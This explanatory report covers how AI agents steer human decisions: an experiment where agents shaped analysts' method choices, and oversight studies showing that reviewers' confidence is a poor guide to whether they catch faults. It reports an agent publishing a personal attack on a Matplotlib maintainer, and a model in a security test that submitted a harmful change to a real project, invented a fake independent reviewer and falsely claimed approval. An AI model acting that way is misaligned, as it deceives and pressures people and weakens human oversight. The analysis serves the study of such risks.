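Following good advice is not necessarily a failure of judgement. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an article on an Italian technology site, points out that all the options were defensible, and that a person can accept a convincing and methodologically sound argument without giving up intellectual independence. An analyst with no strong view about hectares and dollars might reasonably take the agent's suggestion and spend her time on something else.

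That objection is fair to the individual analyst, but her report still lacks the human judgement its reader expects. If the coin had landed the other way, she would probably have accepted the opposite case just as reasonably. She heard the best argument for one side and had to supply the other herself. Herdağdelen and colleagues do not claim to know whether participants were persuaded or simply went along, and the main result would be the same either way.

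Each analyst worked with only one agent, so there was no majority to exert peer pressure. The experiments on groups of agents discussed earlier tested whether adding more agents increases an agent's influence. Here, a single agent that also did much of the work had a great deal of influence on its own.

### Reasons that lose their source

After the task, the analysts explained their choices in writing. Of the analysts, 77% repeated their agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes nearly word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Herdağdelen and colleagues counted any mention, so the share who credited the agent with their arguments may be lower than 15%, although some news reports give 15% as that share.

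The analysts weren't necessarily hiding anything. Someone who is asked why she used difference-in-differences will usually give a reason, not the name of whoever suggested it. Some overlap is likely even without borrowing, because textbooks give the standard arguments for common methods, but that doesn't explain near-verbatim repetition as easily. The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, but their accounts left out where those decisions had come from.

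The analysts also did not seem to notice how much the agent had influenced them. In the final questionnaire, 52% of respondents rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced these analysts about as much as it had influenced those who credited it with the leading role, so a manager could not have identified the most influenced analysts by asking them.

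The missing source matters more when the analyst has colleagues. Suppose an agent's case for a change convinces the maintainer in the earlier example, and she gives the same reasons in her own review. A colleague who opens the pull request will see recommendations from an agent and an experienced person, and may count them as two opinions. Although he might have discounted the agent's message, he has no reason to discount hers. The experiment did not test this step, since nobody else read the analysts' explanations before making a decision.

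### A weaker effect on the recommendation

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended that, compared with 36% when it favoured something else. With about 25 people in each group, the gap is four or five analysts. A simple comparison gives a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to +45 points, so the agent's preference could have had a large effect or none.

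Herdağdelen and colleagues estimated the effect at 17 points in their main analysis (p = 0.069). TecnoAndroid reports that the p-value was 0.037 before adjustment for the participants' characteristics, and that both p-values come from one-sided tests, which check for an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double them, so even the unadjusted result would miss the usual 0.05 threshold.

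The researchers argue that the agent's argument had less influence at this stage because analysts had already calculated the programme's effect and could judge it against the task's threshold of a 3 to 4% improvement in productivity. The agent may sometimes have led analysts to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but this 23-point effect was also not statistically significant (p = 0.110).

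However, the estimate depended on the four earlier choices. If the agent steered an analyst toward methods that gave a high estimate, she could apply the threshold independently and still reach a recommendation that the coin flips had largely determined. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leans on the four choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

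If it holds up, this is the most worrying result in the paper, because a person who reserves the final decision for herself could still be acting on preferences she adopted from the agent. But the analysis was not planned in advance and left out anyone who recommended neither extending nor ending the programme. The sample is also too small for the 82% to be a dependable estimate, though the result is reason enough to run another experiment.

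### How far the result carries

The experiment used one task, one profession and one model, Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers also strengthened the agents' preferences to measure the effect. An ordinary agent might mention both options or favour one only mildly, and an analyst with firm habits or a clearer brief might pay less attention to the agent. The 86% figure is therefore better evidence that agents can steer such choices than of how often they do.

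The programme was also fictional, so no farmer would have suffered from a careless choice. Real stakes might make people more independent, but some evidence suggests they would not help much. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. When an AI offered deliberately wrong suggestions, far fewer people said they didn't know, and accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

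Another 11 analysts in Anthropic's experiment chose to work without an agent. Six of them made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used one, and their median time was 90 minutes, against 65 for those with an agent. The 11 had selected themselves and were less experienced on average, so these differences cannot show what the agent contributed. This limitation does not affect the main result, which compares only analysts who had an agent.

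### Influence without a change in confidence

A University of Michigan study of 482 adults found that participants' confidence did not fall significantly when a chatbot disagreed with them. This seems at first to conflict with how often analysts defer to their agents.

The two studies found different effects on confidence partly because they measured different things. In Anthropic's experiment, analysts who followed the agent closely were about as confident in their conclusions as the others, according to Mediafax. In Quattrociocchi's experiments, confidence nearly doubled while accuracy fell sharply. A person can feel just as sure after changing her answer as she did before, so steady confidence is poor evidence that her judgement hasn't changed.

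The tasks also differed in whether people had already formed a view. People who disagree with a chatbot already have a position, and they may have reasons for it or pride invested in it. Many of the analysts' choices came up in the middle of the work, before they had taken a side, so the agent's argument could be the first one they considered. The agent was also writing their code, so taking its suggestion may have been the easiest way to get on with the job.

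This cannot be the whole explanation, because analysts who had taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent opposed them. They may have only weakly preferred one of two acceptable methods, which would make switching easy. The Michigan result is most relevant to people defending an answer, and the analysts' results to people still deciding how to do a piece of work. A null result also does not rule out a modest loss of confidence.

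### From one analyst to ten teams

Anthropic tested single analysts, so any conclusion about teams is an inference. The simplest case is a set of teams that never speak to one another but use agents with the same preference. If each team independently chooses one option with probability *p*, then:

P(all *n* teams agree) = *p*ⁿ + (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If ten teams each follow the shared preference 86% of the time, all ten agree in 22% of cases. If each team were equally likely to choose either option, all ten would agree in only 0.2%. Using the separate rate for each choice, all ten agree on the measure of productivity in 43% of cases and on which farms to cover in 12%.

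Complete agreement is a demanding standard, and a reader would probably be impressed by eight teams out of ten. The table also shows what happens if the agents are less persuasive, or if they do not all lean the same way:

| Assumption | Chance that a team picks option A | All ten agree | At least eight agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even choices, no influence | 50% | 0.2% | 11% |
| All agents favour A, teams follow 70% of the time | 70% | 3% | 38% |
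| Each agent has an 80% chance of favouring A, teams follow 86% of the time | 72% | 4% | 43% |
| All agents favour A, teams follow 86% of the time | 86% | 22% | 85% |

The comparison with an even split probably exaggerates the change, because analysts already share textbooks and habits. If 80% of them preferred option A without any AI, all ten teams would agree 11% of the time. An agent that favoured option B could make analysts' choices more varied, at least while only some of them used it.

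The assumption that agents share a preference needs the most support. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) gave agents a question and data that many human teams had analysed in an earlier study. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used methods about as varied as the human teams', and Claude Code's were substantially more varied, with nearly three times as many versions of the analysis. Both agents' conclusions were broadly consistent with the human teams'.

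That is good evidence against the idea that every agent has a single favourite method, but weaker evidence about advice, because an agent can run many versions of an analysis and still recommend the same one every time. The study also found that preferences can enter through the wording of conclusions. When Claude Code was prompted to select findings that supported the hypothesis, its distribution of estimates hardly changed, but its written conclusions followed the instruction almost completely. Teams that received only the agents' conclusions could come to share a slant that was absent from the estimates.

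When agents share a preference between two defensible methods, agreement among ten teams becomes weaker evidence, because the finding may depend on choices that one model made for all of them. The researchers are particularly concerned about research on AI safety, where agents already run experiments and analyse results that people are supposed to check independently.

They suggest that agents present the case for both options, that organisations decide explicitly which choices people must make, and that experts give their own view before the agent recommends anything. The experiment gives a rough idea of what the last suggestion might achieve. If ten teams followed the agent only 77% of the time, like the analysts who had stated a preference, all ten would agree in 7% of cases instead of 22%. But those analysts had formed their preferences unprompted, and people may more easily abandon a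 view they write down only because a form requires it.

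## Agents that pressured software maintainers

The analysts in Anthropic's experiment were using an agent to help with their work. In two incidents in 2026, AI agents pressured software maintainers who had not asked for their help and who turned them down.

Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, where almost anyone can propose a change, called a pull request, and comment on it. Only people with write access can merge the change into the software. Comments from strangers have no formal force, but they can still influence a maintainer's decision, because careful review takes time and many maintainers are volunteers. If a user writes that she has read a change and it works, the maintainer may read it less closely, which is informational influence. If several users complain that he is holding up the project, he may approve the change to avoid the unpleasantness, which is normative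 influence.

Support from strangers is useful only if they are real and separate people, and a GitHub account does not prove that. The odds that a change is sound, once a stranger has endorsed it, are:

odds after = odds before × P(endorsed, if sound) ÷ P(endorsed, if harmful)

In an invented example, 99 of every 100 pull requests are sound and one is harmful. Strangers endorse 5% of the sound ones, and attackers arrange endorsements for half of the harmful ones. About 9% of endorsed changes are then harmful, compared with 1% of all changes. Praise from an unknown account is a reason to look more closely at a change whenever attackers arrange praise more often than honest contributors attract it.

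### The xz Utils precedent

People used this kind of pressure before AI agents did. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include, and for years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it mostly alone. In 2021, an account called Jia Tan began sending him useful changes. In 2022, other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow, and one wrote that there would be no progress without a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby.

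Jia Tan later became a co-maintainer, and releases published from that account in early 2024 contained a backdoor, a hidden way into affected computers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in March while investigating why logins were taking about half a second longer than usual.

Many people who have studied the case believe the complaining accounts were fake, because they had almost no history elsewhere, but nobody has publicly established who ran them. It is also unclear how much the complaints influenced Collin. In the same exchange, he mentioned that Jia Tan had already been helping him and might take on a larger role, so the complaints may only have sped up a decision he was already considering. They were hard to dismiss because the project really was short of help. They also concerned who should have authority over the project rather than any particular code change, so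 once Jia Tan had that authority, there was much less need to persuade anyone.

### A public attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib is a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Its volunteers had been dealing with a flood of AI-generated code, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun opened a pull request that offered a small speedup. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed it because the project required a human contributor.

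The software developer Willison (2026) recounts that the agent replied on the pull request with a link to a blog post about Shambaugh and told him to "Judge the code, not the coder." The post, about 1,100 words long, accused Shambaugh of prejudice and gatekeeping. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026), the agent had researched him before publishing it, and he disputed some of the post's claims. The agent later posted an apology but left the original post up, and it kept submitting changes to other projects.

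In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives two reasons for refusing the request. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions, to limit the burden on its volunteers. The maintainers had also set this task aside to teach newcomers, and Shambaugh had spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to make the change himself. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and too dependent on the type of machine to be worthwhile, so they would not have merged the code anyway.

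One reader of Shambaugh's blog objected that he could have avoided the dispute by refusing the code on technical grounds. That might have given the agent less to complain about, but the maintainers reached their technical judgement only after more discussion. A rule about who may contribute lets a volunteer close a request before having that discussion.

The attack persuaded some people. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its post rather than to his account of events or the full GitHub discussion. This is the target's own impression, and online commenters are not a representative sample, but it suggests that the attack was more persuasive to people who had not seen the original exchange.

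### How much the agent did on its own

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs, submit the fixes and blog often about its work. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

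The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reprints the operator's statement with Shambaugh's analysis. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After hearing about the negative reaction, the operator told the agent only to "act more professional". The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for another six days.

A plain-English file defined the agent's personality. It included instructions not to stand down when the agent was right and not to let people or other AIs bully it, but also not to be obnoxious. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when the line about standing down was added. So even if the agent wrote the attack unprompted, a person may have made such behaviour likely by writing that line, or the agent may have added it itself.

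Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. The pull request, the attack and the apology all came within 59 hours of continuous activity. The agent's posts also read like AI writing, contained obvious factual errors and appeared too quickly for a person to have written them by hand.

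This evidence makes a human impostor unlikely, but it does little to show whether the operator ordered the attack, because an agent would write quickly and in the style of an AI with or without orders. The argument that the agent acted on its own depends more on the operator's account, the apology and the absence of further attacks. The last two fit poorly with a deliberate provocation. No outsider has seen the private messages between the operator and the agent.

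Shambaugh argues that an agent's exact degree of autonomy hardly matters to the targets of such attacks, since they face the same accusations either way. But it matters a great deal for predicting whether agents will start such campaigns unprompted. The incident is good evidence that an agent can carry out a public attack on a maintainer, but weaker evidence that this agent did so on its own initiative.

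### Invented agreement during a security test

The second incident is much better documented because it happened during a test whose organisers could review what the agents had done. The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, was measuring how well AI models could break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model for cybersecurity work, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

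A single Mythos 5 agent took most of these actions in one effort between 25 and 28 July 2026. The agent mistakenly concluded that a real open-source project was connected to its task and submitted a harmful change to it. It then spent 34 hours trying to get the change accepted, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

When a bystander publicly warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it. The agent then posed as another person on a second account and said it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. The first account thanked the second for its "independent verification" (Willison, 2026). AISI's summary of the agent's reasoning indicates that the agent meant the second account's comment to pass for independent feedback. SecurityBrief UK, which attributes the phrase "fabricated social proof" to AISI, reports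 that the second account appeared after the maintainer had declined the change, but AISI's timeline puts it after the bystander's warning.

The agent also wrote to the project's maintainers under invented identities and urged them to merge the change. It told one maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair", according to Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026). In a message left for other AI agents, it falsely claimed that the change had been approved. None of this worked, and the maintainer closed the pull request. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

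### The test conditions

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity because it wanted to measure the models' full capability. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms both conditions. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people outside the test. In some runs, a configuration error also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task by the intended route. The error does not fully explain what happened, since agents acted similarly in some runs with the right instructions.

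The instructions also encouraged persistence. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, notes that AISI published the exact prompt, and argues that the models found loopholes in the rules rather than breaking them. A reader's comment on his post quotes a line telling the agents not to give up if their first approach failed. MJ Rathbun's personality file contained similar encouragement. Someone might give an agent either instruction to help it finish a difficult job, without imagining that it would pressure strangers. But the great majority of AISI's runs went as intended, so encouraging an agent to persist does not usually lead to such pressure.

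AISI cautions that it saw few events, under very specific conditions, and cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. In its first report, AISI was also unsure whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

In October, AISI (2026) published a further investigation of why the model had acted as it did, for which researchers recreated the test in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. However, it also frequently went ahead in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Its apparent belief that its targets were simulated therefore only partly explains its behaviour. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in models from other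 companies.

### Public shaming and invented agreement

MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh's reputation after he refused to merge its code. It acted under a single name, and the pressure depended on whether readers would take its side. Shambaugh might have ended the dispute by merging the code, even if his opinion of it had not improved. This is normative influence, though the threat was to his standing with the public rather than within a group.

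The Mythos 5 agent mainly tried to make approval look safe. Its second account offered the maintainer what appeared to be another person's judgement of the code, which is informational influence. The false reviewer could succeed just by making the maintainer doubt the bystander's warning or feel that somebody else had already checked the code, without shaming anyone or winning over the public.

The risks to the attacker also differ. Readers who believed MJ Rathbun's post became real supporters, who might have kept defending the agent after learning more about it. An invented supporter becomes useless once people suspect who controls it, and the discovery also discredits the original request. But inventing a supporter takes far less work than persuading one, and an agent can try again under a new name. In the xz Utils case, the false accounts seem to have combined the two methods by shaming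 Collin while posing as several dissatisfied users.

Nobody measured how either incident affected the maintainers' judgement. In the laboratory studies described earlier, unanimous agents had small and inconsistent effects. Neither maintainer faced a unanimous group, since Shambaugh had colleagues and a bystander in the other project was already saying that the code was dangerous.

### What other people, rules and authority contributed

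Other people clearly mattered in the AISI case. A bystander who suspected the code examined it safely and warned everyone in public. The Hacker News credits this person with stopping the attack, while AISI credits human review and good security practice more generally. Either way, the maintainer had a warning to weigh against one account's assurance. The bystander may have made it easier for him to hold out, as a truthful partner did for Asch's subjects. The maintainer could also check the bystander's claim by reading the code, whereas "I found nothing wrong" gave him nothing specific to look for.

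It is unclear whether the maintainer would have noticed the harmful code without the warning. AISI says that in several cases the outcome was close and depended on human vigilance. In many small projects, the only person watching new pull requests is the one who decides whether to accept them.

A written policy seems to have mattered more at Matplotlib. It let Shambaugh refuse the request without first judging the code, and give a reason that applied to every AI contributor. An accusation of personal prejudice is weaker when the decision follows an existing rule. The refusal was also based on the fact that the contributor was not a person, which the blog post could not change.

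The same policy would have been much less useful against the Mythos 5 agent, which posed as human, than against MJ Rathbun, whose profile and website made it fairly obvious that it was an AI. Such rules, like legal duties to disclose AI use, work best on agents that disclose they are AI. For the others, a project needs rules that apply to everyone, such as requiring a trusted reviewer to read each change before anyone merges it. Under that rule, an unknown account's endorsement would not count as a review, however convincing it sounded.

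Both projects also had someone with the authority to refuse, and refusing took very little effort. In Darley and Latané's experiment, the victim got no help unless somebody acted, so hesitation was dangerous. A pull request usually stays out of the software until someone merges it, so a maintainer who hesitates, or assumes that a colleague is dealing with it, normally leaves the code unchanged. Diffusion of responsibility becomes dangerous if a maintainer merges a change because he assumes that someone else has reviewed it. The second account encouraged this assumption.

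A named decision-maker is also an easy target to identify, as Shambaugh was for MJ Rathbun. The xz Utils project depended so heavily on one tired volunteer that gaining his trust was enough to gain control of the releases. Shambaugh was better protected because his team had a shared policy and his colleagues could examine the code with him after the attack. A team can have one person sign off on a change without leaving that person to resist the pressure alone.

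The Matplotlib outcome is still weak evidence that any of these protections worked against the pressure. Shambaugh had closed the request before the attack began, and the maintainers later decided the code was not worth merging. The incident does not show what he would have done if the agent had offered an excellent change and the project had no rule against it.

### Why two failures do not give a success rate

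Neither agent got its change accepted, but two incidents are too few to show how often such pressure works. Even if they were a random sample, the true success rate could be as high as 78% at the usual 95% confidence level, because two attempts would then both fail about 5% of the time (0.22²).

AISI's larger numbers measure how often agents misbehaved, not how often they persuaded anyone. The Hacker News points out that Mythos 5's 17 actions against GPT-5.6 Sol's two is "a count, not a rate". GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from one of its 35 runs (3%), so Mythos 5's 17 must have come from nine of its 43 (21%). These rates may not be comparable, because the two models may not have faced the same conditions. The runs were also not fully independent, because later agents found and used messages and accounts that one agent had left online.

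In its own analysis, Anthropic got a much higher figure when it restarted the test from a particular point in the original transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The 83% applies only once an agent has reached that point, so it does not conflict with the 21%. It also measures only attempts, not how a maintainer would respond to them.

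The two incidents are not a random sample. AISI discovered its case because the security team noticed unusual network traffic, and the Matplotlib case became known because Shambaugh wrote about it. Many failed attempts probably go unreported because maintainers just close suspicious requests. Successful attempts are even harder to count, because a maintainer who believes a false endorsement thinks the change is popular and has no reason to report it. In the xz Utils case, nearly two years passed between the complaints on the mailing list and Freund's discovery.

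## People who check the work of agents

Most people who review an agent's work receive a draft that looks finished and decide how closely to examine it, without facing complaints or false endorsements. They can misjudge how much scrutiny it needs even when the agent puts no pressure on them, and an employer who worries about that may add a second reviewer.

### Feeling careful and finding the fault

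In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills. Each used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a fault that made the supplied tests fail, and in the last two it had a fault that the tests missed. The researchers had warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions.

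They distinguish three kinds of oversight:

| Kind of oversight | Meaning | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived | How carefully and successfully people think they checked | Ratings of their own confidence and thoroughness, from 1 to 5 |
| Behavioural | What they visibly did to check the agent's first output | Reading code, rereading requirements, running their own tests, questioning the agent |
| Effective | Whether their checking dealt with the fault | Fixed or not fixed |

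A manager can easily assess perceived and behavioural oversight. The maintainer in the earlier example can say how sure she is, and the project's records may show that she ran the tests and asked a question. Effective oversight is much harder to assess, because someone has to know about the fault to tell whether she missed it. The researchers could measure it only because they had planted the faults.

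### Where the checks stopped

People fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden faults for which the researchers had results. They did at least one check beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 tasks, so most failures happened despite extra checks. In 34 of the 43 failures, they never produced evidence that could have exposed the fault. In five others they had the evidence but misread it, and in four they recognised the fault but did not fix it.

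One task shows how a reasonable check can miss a fault. The agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, and a test with a cancelled charge, though reasonable, would not. A charge followed by an equal refund would expose the fault, because the balance should be zero. Some participants only asked the agent to check its own code, which left the agent that made the mistake to choose the tests. Agents that check one another can have the same problem.

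Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their results. They rated it at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed the fault. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they fixed the fault and 4.12 when they did not. Showing participants how their first three solutions had done did not significantly improve the match between confidence and results.

Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people fixed one hidden fault and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. People also spent longer when they fixed a fault (10.8 minutes) than when they missed one (5.8 minutes), though part of that gap may be the time needed for the repair.

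People fixed 28% of the hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of their checks addressed the right risk and they recognised more of the faults. Seeing their earlier mistakes may have helped, though so may practice. Programming skill also seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

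The exercises were short, and one participant admitted making less effort because the stakes felt low. The share of faults fixed also ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall 39% is a poor guide to how often reviewers miss faults at work. The result about confidence is more useful because it held in both rounds.

### When a better AI gets less attention

Success can make people less careful. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 AI users, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." In the experiment, people fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and overall, participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure. This is not good evidence that alertness fades so quickly,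 but it is a reason to test whether it does.

If people need occasional failures to stay alert, a more reliable AI could make them worse reviewers. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, explored this possibility with a mathematical model and an experiment. In simplified form, checking is worth the effort to a reviewer if:

P(AI is wrong) × P(check catches the error) × value of avoiding the error > cost of checking

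As an AI improves, it makes fewer errors, so its reviewer has less to gain from checking. In an invented example, an AI is wrong in 20% of cases and its reviewer catches 60% of the errors, so 8% of cases end up wrong. A better AI is wrong in only 10% of cases, but its reviewer checks less carefully and catches only 10% of the errors, so 9% of cases end up wrong.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave some of them an algorithm's recommendations. The recruiters had to judge applicants' mathematical ability, according to the writer Ethan Mollick, quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*. Big Think reports that recruiters with higher-quality AI did worse than those with lower-quality AI. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed the recommendations blindly and did not improve with practice, whereas those with the weaker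 AI did improve.

Blind following cannot fully explain the result. If recruiters had copied every recommendation, they would have been exactly as accurate as their AI, so those with the better AI should have done better. Either recruiters with the weaker AI added a lot of good judgement of their own, or those with the better AI overruled it at the wrong times.

A reviewer may check less because the effort outweighs the benefit to her, not because she is lazy or biased. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (2026) models a worker who rationally makes this tradeoff. If her employer loses more from an error than she does, she may check less than the employer would want. In the model, a tiny difference in two workers' ability to check may lead one to verify carefully and the other to delegate nearly everything.

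People can also get better results while paying less attention. In an experiment from Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, 80 students did a simplified flight simulation, half of them with an automated aid that announced most events. Of six events that the aid failed to announce, students who had it missed 2.44 on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. But across all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89, while those without it responded correctly to 84. The aid made students less watchful, but it was right often enough to improve their overall results.

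### An AI tool or an AI employee

What employers call an AI can also change how people review its work. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, and 23% said their organisation already listed AI agents on a chart of its staff or workflow. About a week later, 857 managers took part in an experiment, and the analysis includes the 813 who passed an attention check.

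The managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Finance managers got budgets, and the others got job descriptions. One group read that they had used an AI tool to write the drafts. Another read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee that reported to them, and a third read that a human employee called Alex had written the drafts. The documents were the same in all three groups.

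Across all the managers, the AI-employee label made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. The effects appeared only among those whose organisations already listed AI agents:

| Managers whose organisations list AI agents | AI tool | AI employee |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 37% | 30% |
| Review score, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for another reviewer when this could cost them | 50% | 72% |
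| Share of responsibility given to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Share of responsibility given to the AI | 19% | 27% |

The review score, F1, rewards finding errors and penalises false alarms. Most accounts of the experiment repeat that it fell by about 16%, sometimes without saying that the fall applied only to some managers. The Boston Consulting Group's summary of the team's *Harvard Business Review* article, *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), says that managers identified 18% fewer errors, as if this applied to all of them. Rogelberg's *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026) does the same. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* is more careful, and notes that the label barely mattered for most managers.

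The subgroup was also small, with about 62 managers in each of the three groups if it made up 23% of the 813. Based on the published standard errors, tests of whether the label affected this subgroup differently from other managers give p-values of about 0.03 for the review score, 0.004 for asking for another reviewer, and between 0.06 and 0.08 for the two shares of responsibility. The paper describes its outcomes as registered in advance but does not describe the comparison between subgroups that way.

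Wiles and colleagues argue that the label works only where people take it seriously, as they might if their own employer uses it. This is plausible, but the researchers did not randomly assign managers to organisations that use the label, which were larger on average and had more junior managers. They found that firm size, the technology industry and daily AI use did not produce the same pattern, but they do not report a similar test for seniority.

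The two AI descriptions differed in time on the team as well as job title. Finance managers read that they had "recently started using" the AI tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months. A manager might trust a system more after six months than after a few weeks. The human Alex had also been there for six months, and managers did not check his work significantly worse than the AI tool's. This suggests that time on the team is not the whole explanation, but people may expect more consistency from software than from a recent hire.

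### Who feels responsible

The usual explanation for the weaker reviews is that managers felt less responsible for them. Wiles told HCAMag that they seemed to think "it's already not my job." However, the managers divided up responsibility after reviewing. Someone who had checked carelessly might assign more of it to ALEX-3 to excuse herself, so the weaker reviews could be the cause rather than the effect.

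*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) argues that pairing an employee with an AI can make the employee seem mainly responsible when a decision causes harm. Colleagues could therefore hold a manager more responsible for ALEX-3's mistakes even if she feels less responsible for them.

Wiles recommends giving every agent a human owner who answers for its work. This would make clear who is responsible, but may not make that person more careful. Mosier, Skitka and Heers placed airline-style accountability demands on pilots in a flight simulator and found no significant effect on performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, found after the main analysis, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

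Employers sometimes give an AI a job title, hoping that staff will accept it more readily. Kropp and colleagues say that the label did not meaningfully increase managers' intention to adopt AI, but 89% of those in the AI-tool group already wanted to adopt it, so there was little room for an increase. Rogelberg reports that the label raised worries about job losses by 7%, whereas the working paper found no significant effect on job insecurity. In the paper's survey, managers whose leaders described AI as a teammate or employee were more worried about their jobs, but this correlation does not show that the description caused the worry.

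The extra requests for another reviewer look worse in press accounts than in the data. Kropp described them to Rogelberg as "passing the buck". The researchers expected most managers to ask for a second review if asking carried no penalty, and nearly all did. They had therefore planned another version of the question that made managers think about whether they needed one. In that version, managers who had found fewer than half the errors gained three tickets by asking, and those who had found more than half lost three. Managers in the subgroup made the right choice in this version about 17 percentage points more often with the AI-employee label than with the AI-tool label. Some may have known that they had reviewed badly. Others may have simply asked more often, which was usually correct because the typical manager found fewer than half the errors.

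### What a second reviewer adds

Whether a second reviewer helps depends on how much each reviewer relaxes because the other is there. Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 40% of errors. If two reviewers both relax and each misses 65%, together they miss 42% (65% × 65%), which is slightly worse than one careful reviewer. If only one relaxes, they miss 26%, and if neither does, they miss 16%.

These figures assume that the reviewers' misses are independent, so an error that one overlooks is no harder for the other to find. Otherwise, if each catches a share *r* of errors and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*:

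P(both miss an error) = (1 − *r*)² + *ρr*(1 − *r*)

| Share each reviewer catches | Both miss, independent | Both miss, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16% | 28% |
| 50% | 25% | 38% |
| 40% | 36% | 48% |
| 35% | 42% | 54% |

If two reviewers miss errors independently, together they catch more than the careful individual as long as each catches more than about 37% of errors. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, each must catch more than about 47%.

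Reviewers can miss the same faults even if they never communicate, because some faults are harder to spot than others. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people fixed 8% of the faults in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest, an average of about 42%. If every fault in these two tasks had that average chance of being fixed, two independent reviewers would both miss 34% of them. Using each task's own rate instead, pairs would miss 85% of the faults in the hard task and 6% in the easy one, an average of 45%. A second reviewer therefore adds least on the hardest tasks, where the first misses the most, unless the second knows something different or runs a different test.

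### Two people in a simulated cockpit

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) tested whether a second person protects against automation bias. Skitka's NASA report describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. An automated aid failed to announce six events that needed a response and gave six wrong instructions that the other instruments contradicted. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always accurate.

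Either result was plausible. Two people have twice as many chances to notice a problem, and an audience can make people work harder. But people tend to put in less effort in a group. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen, and groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

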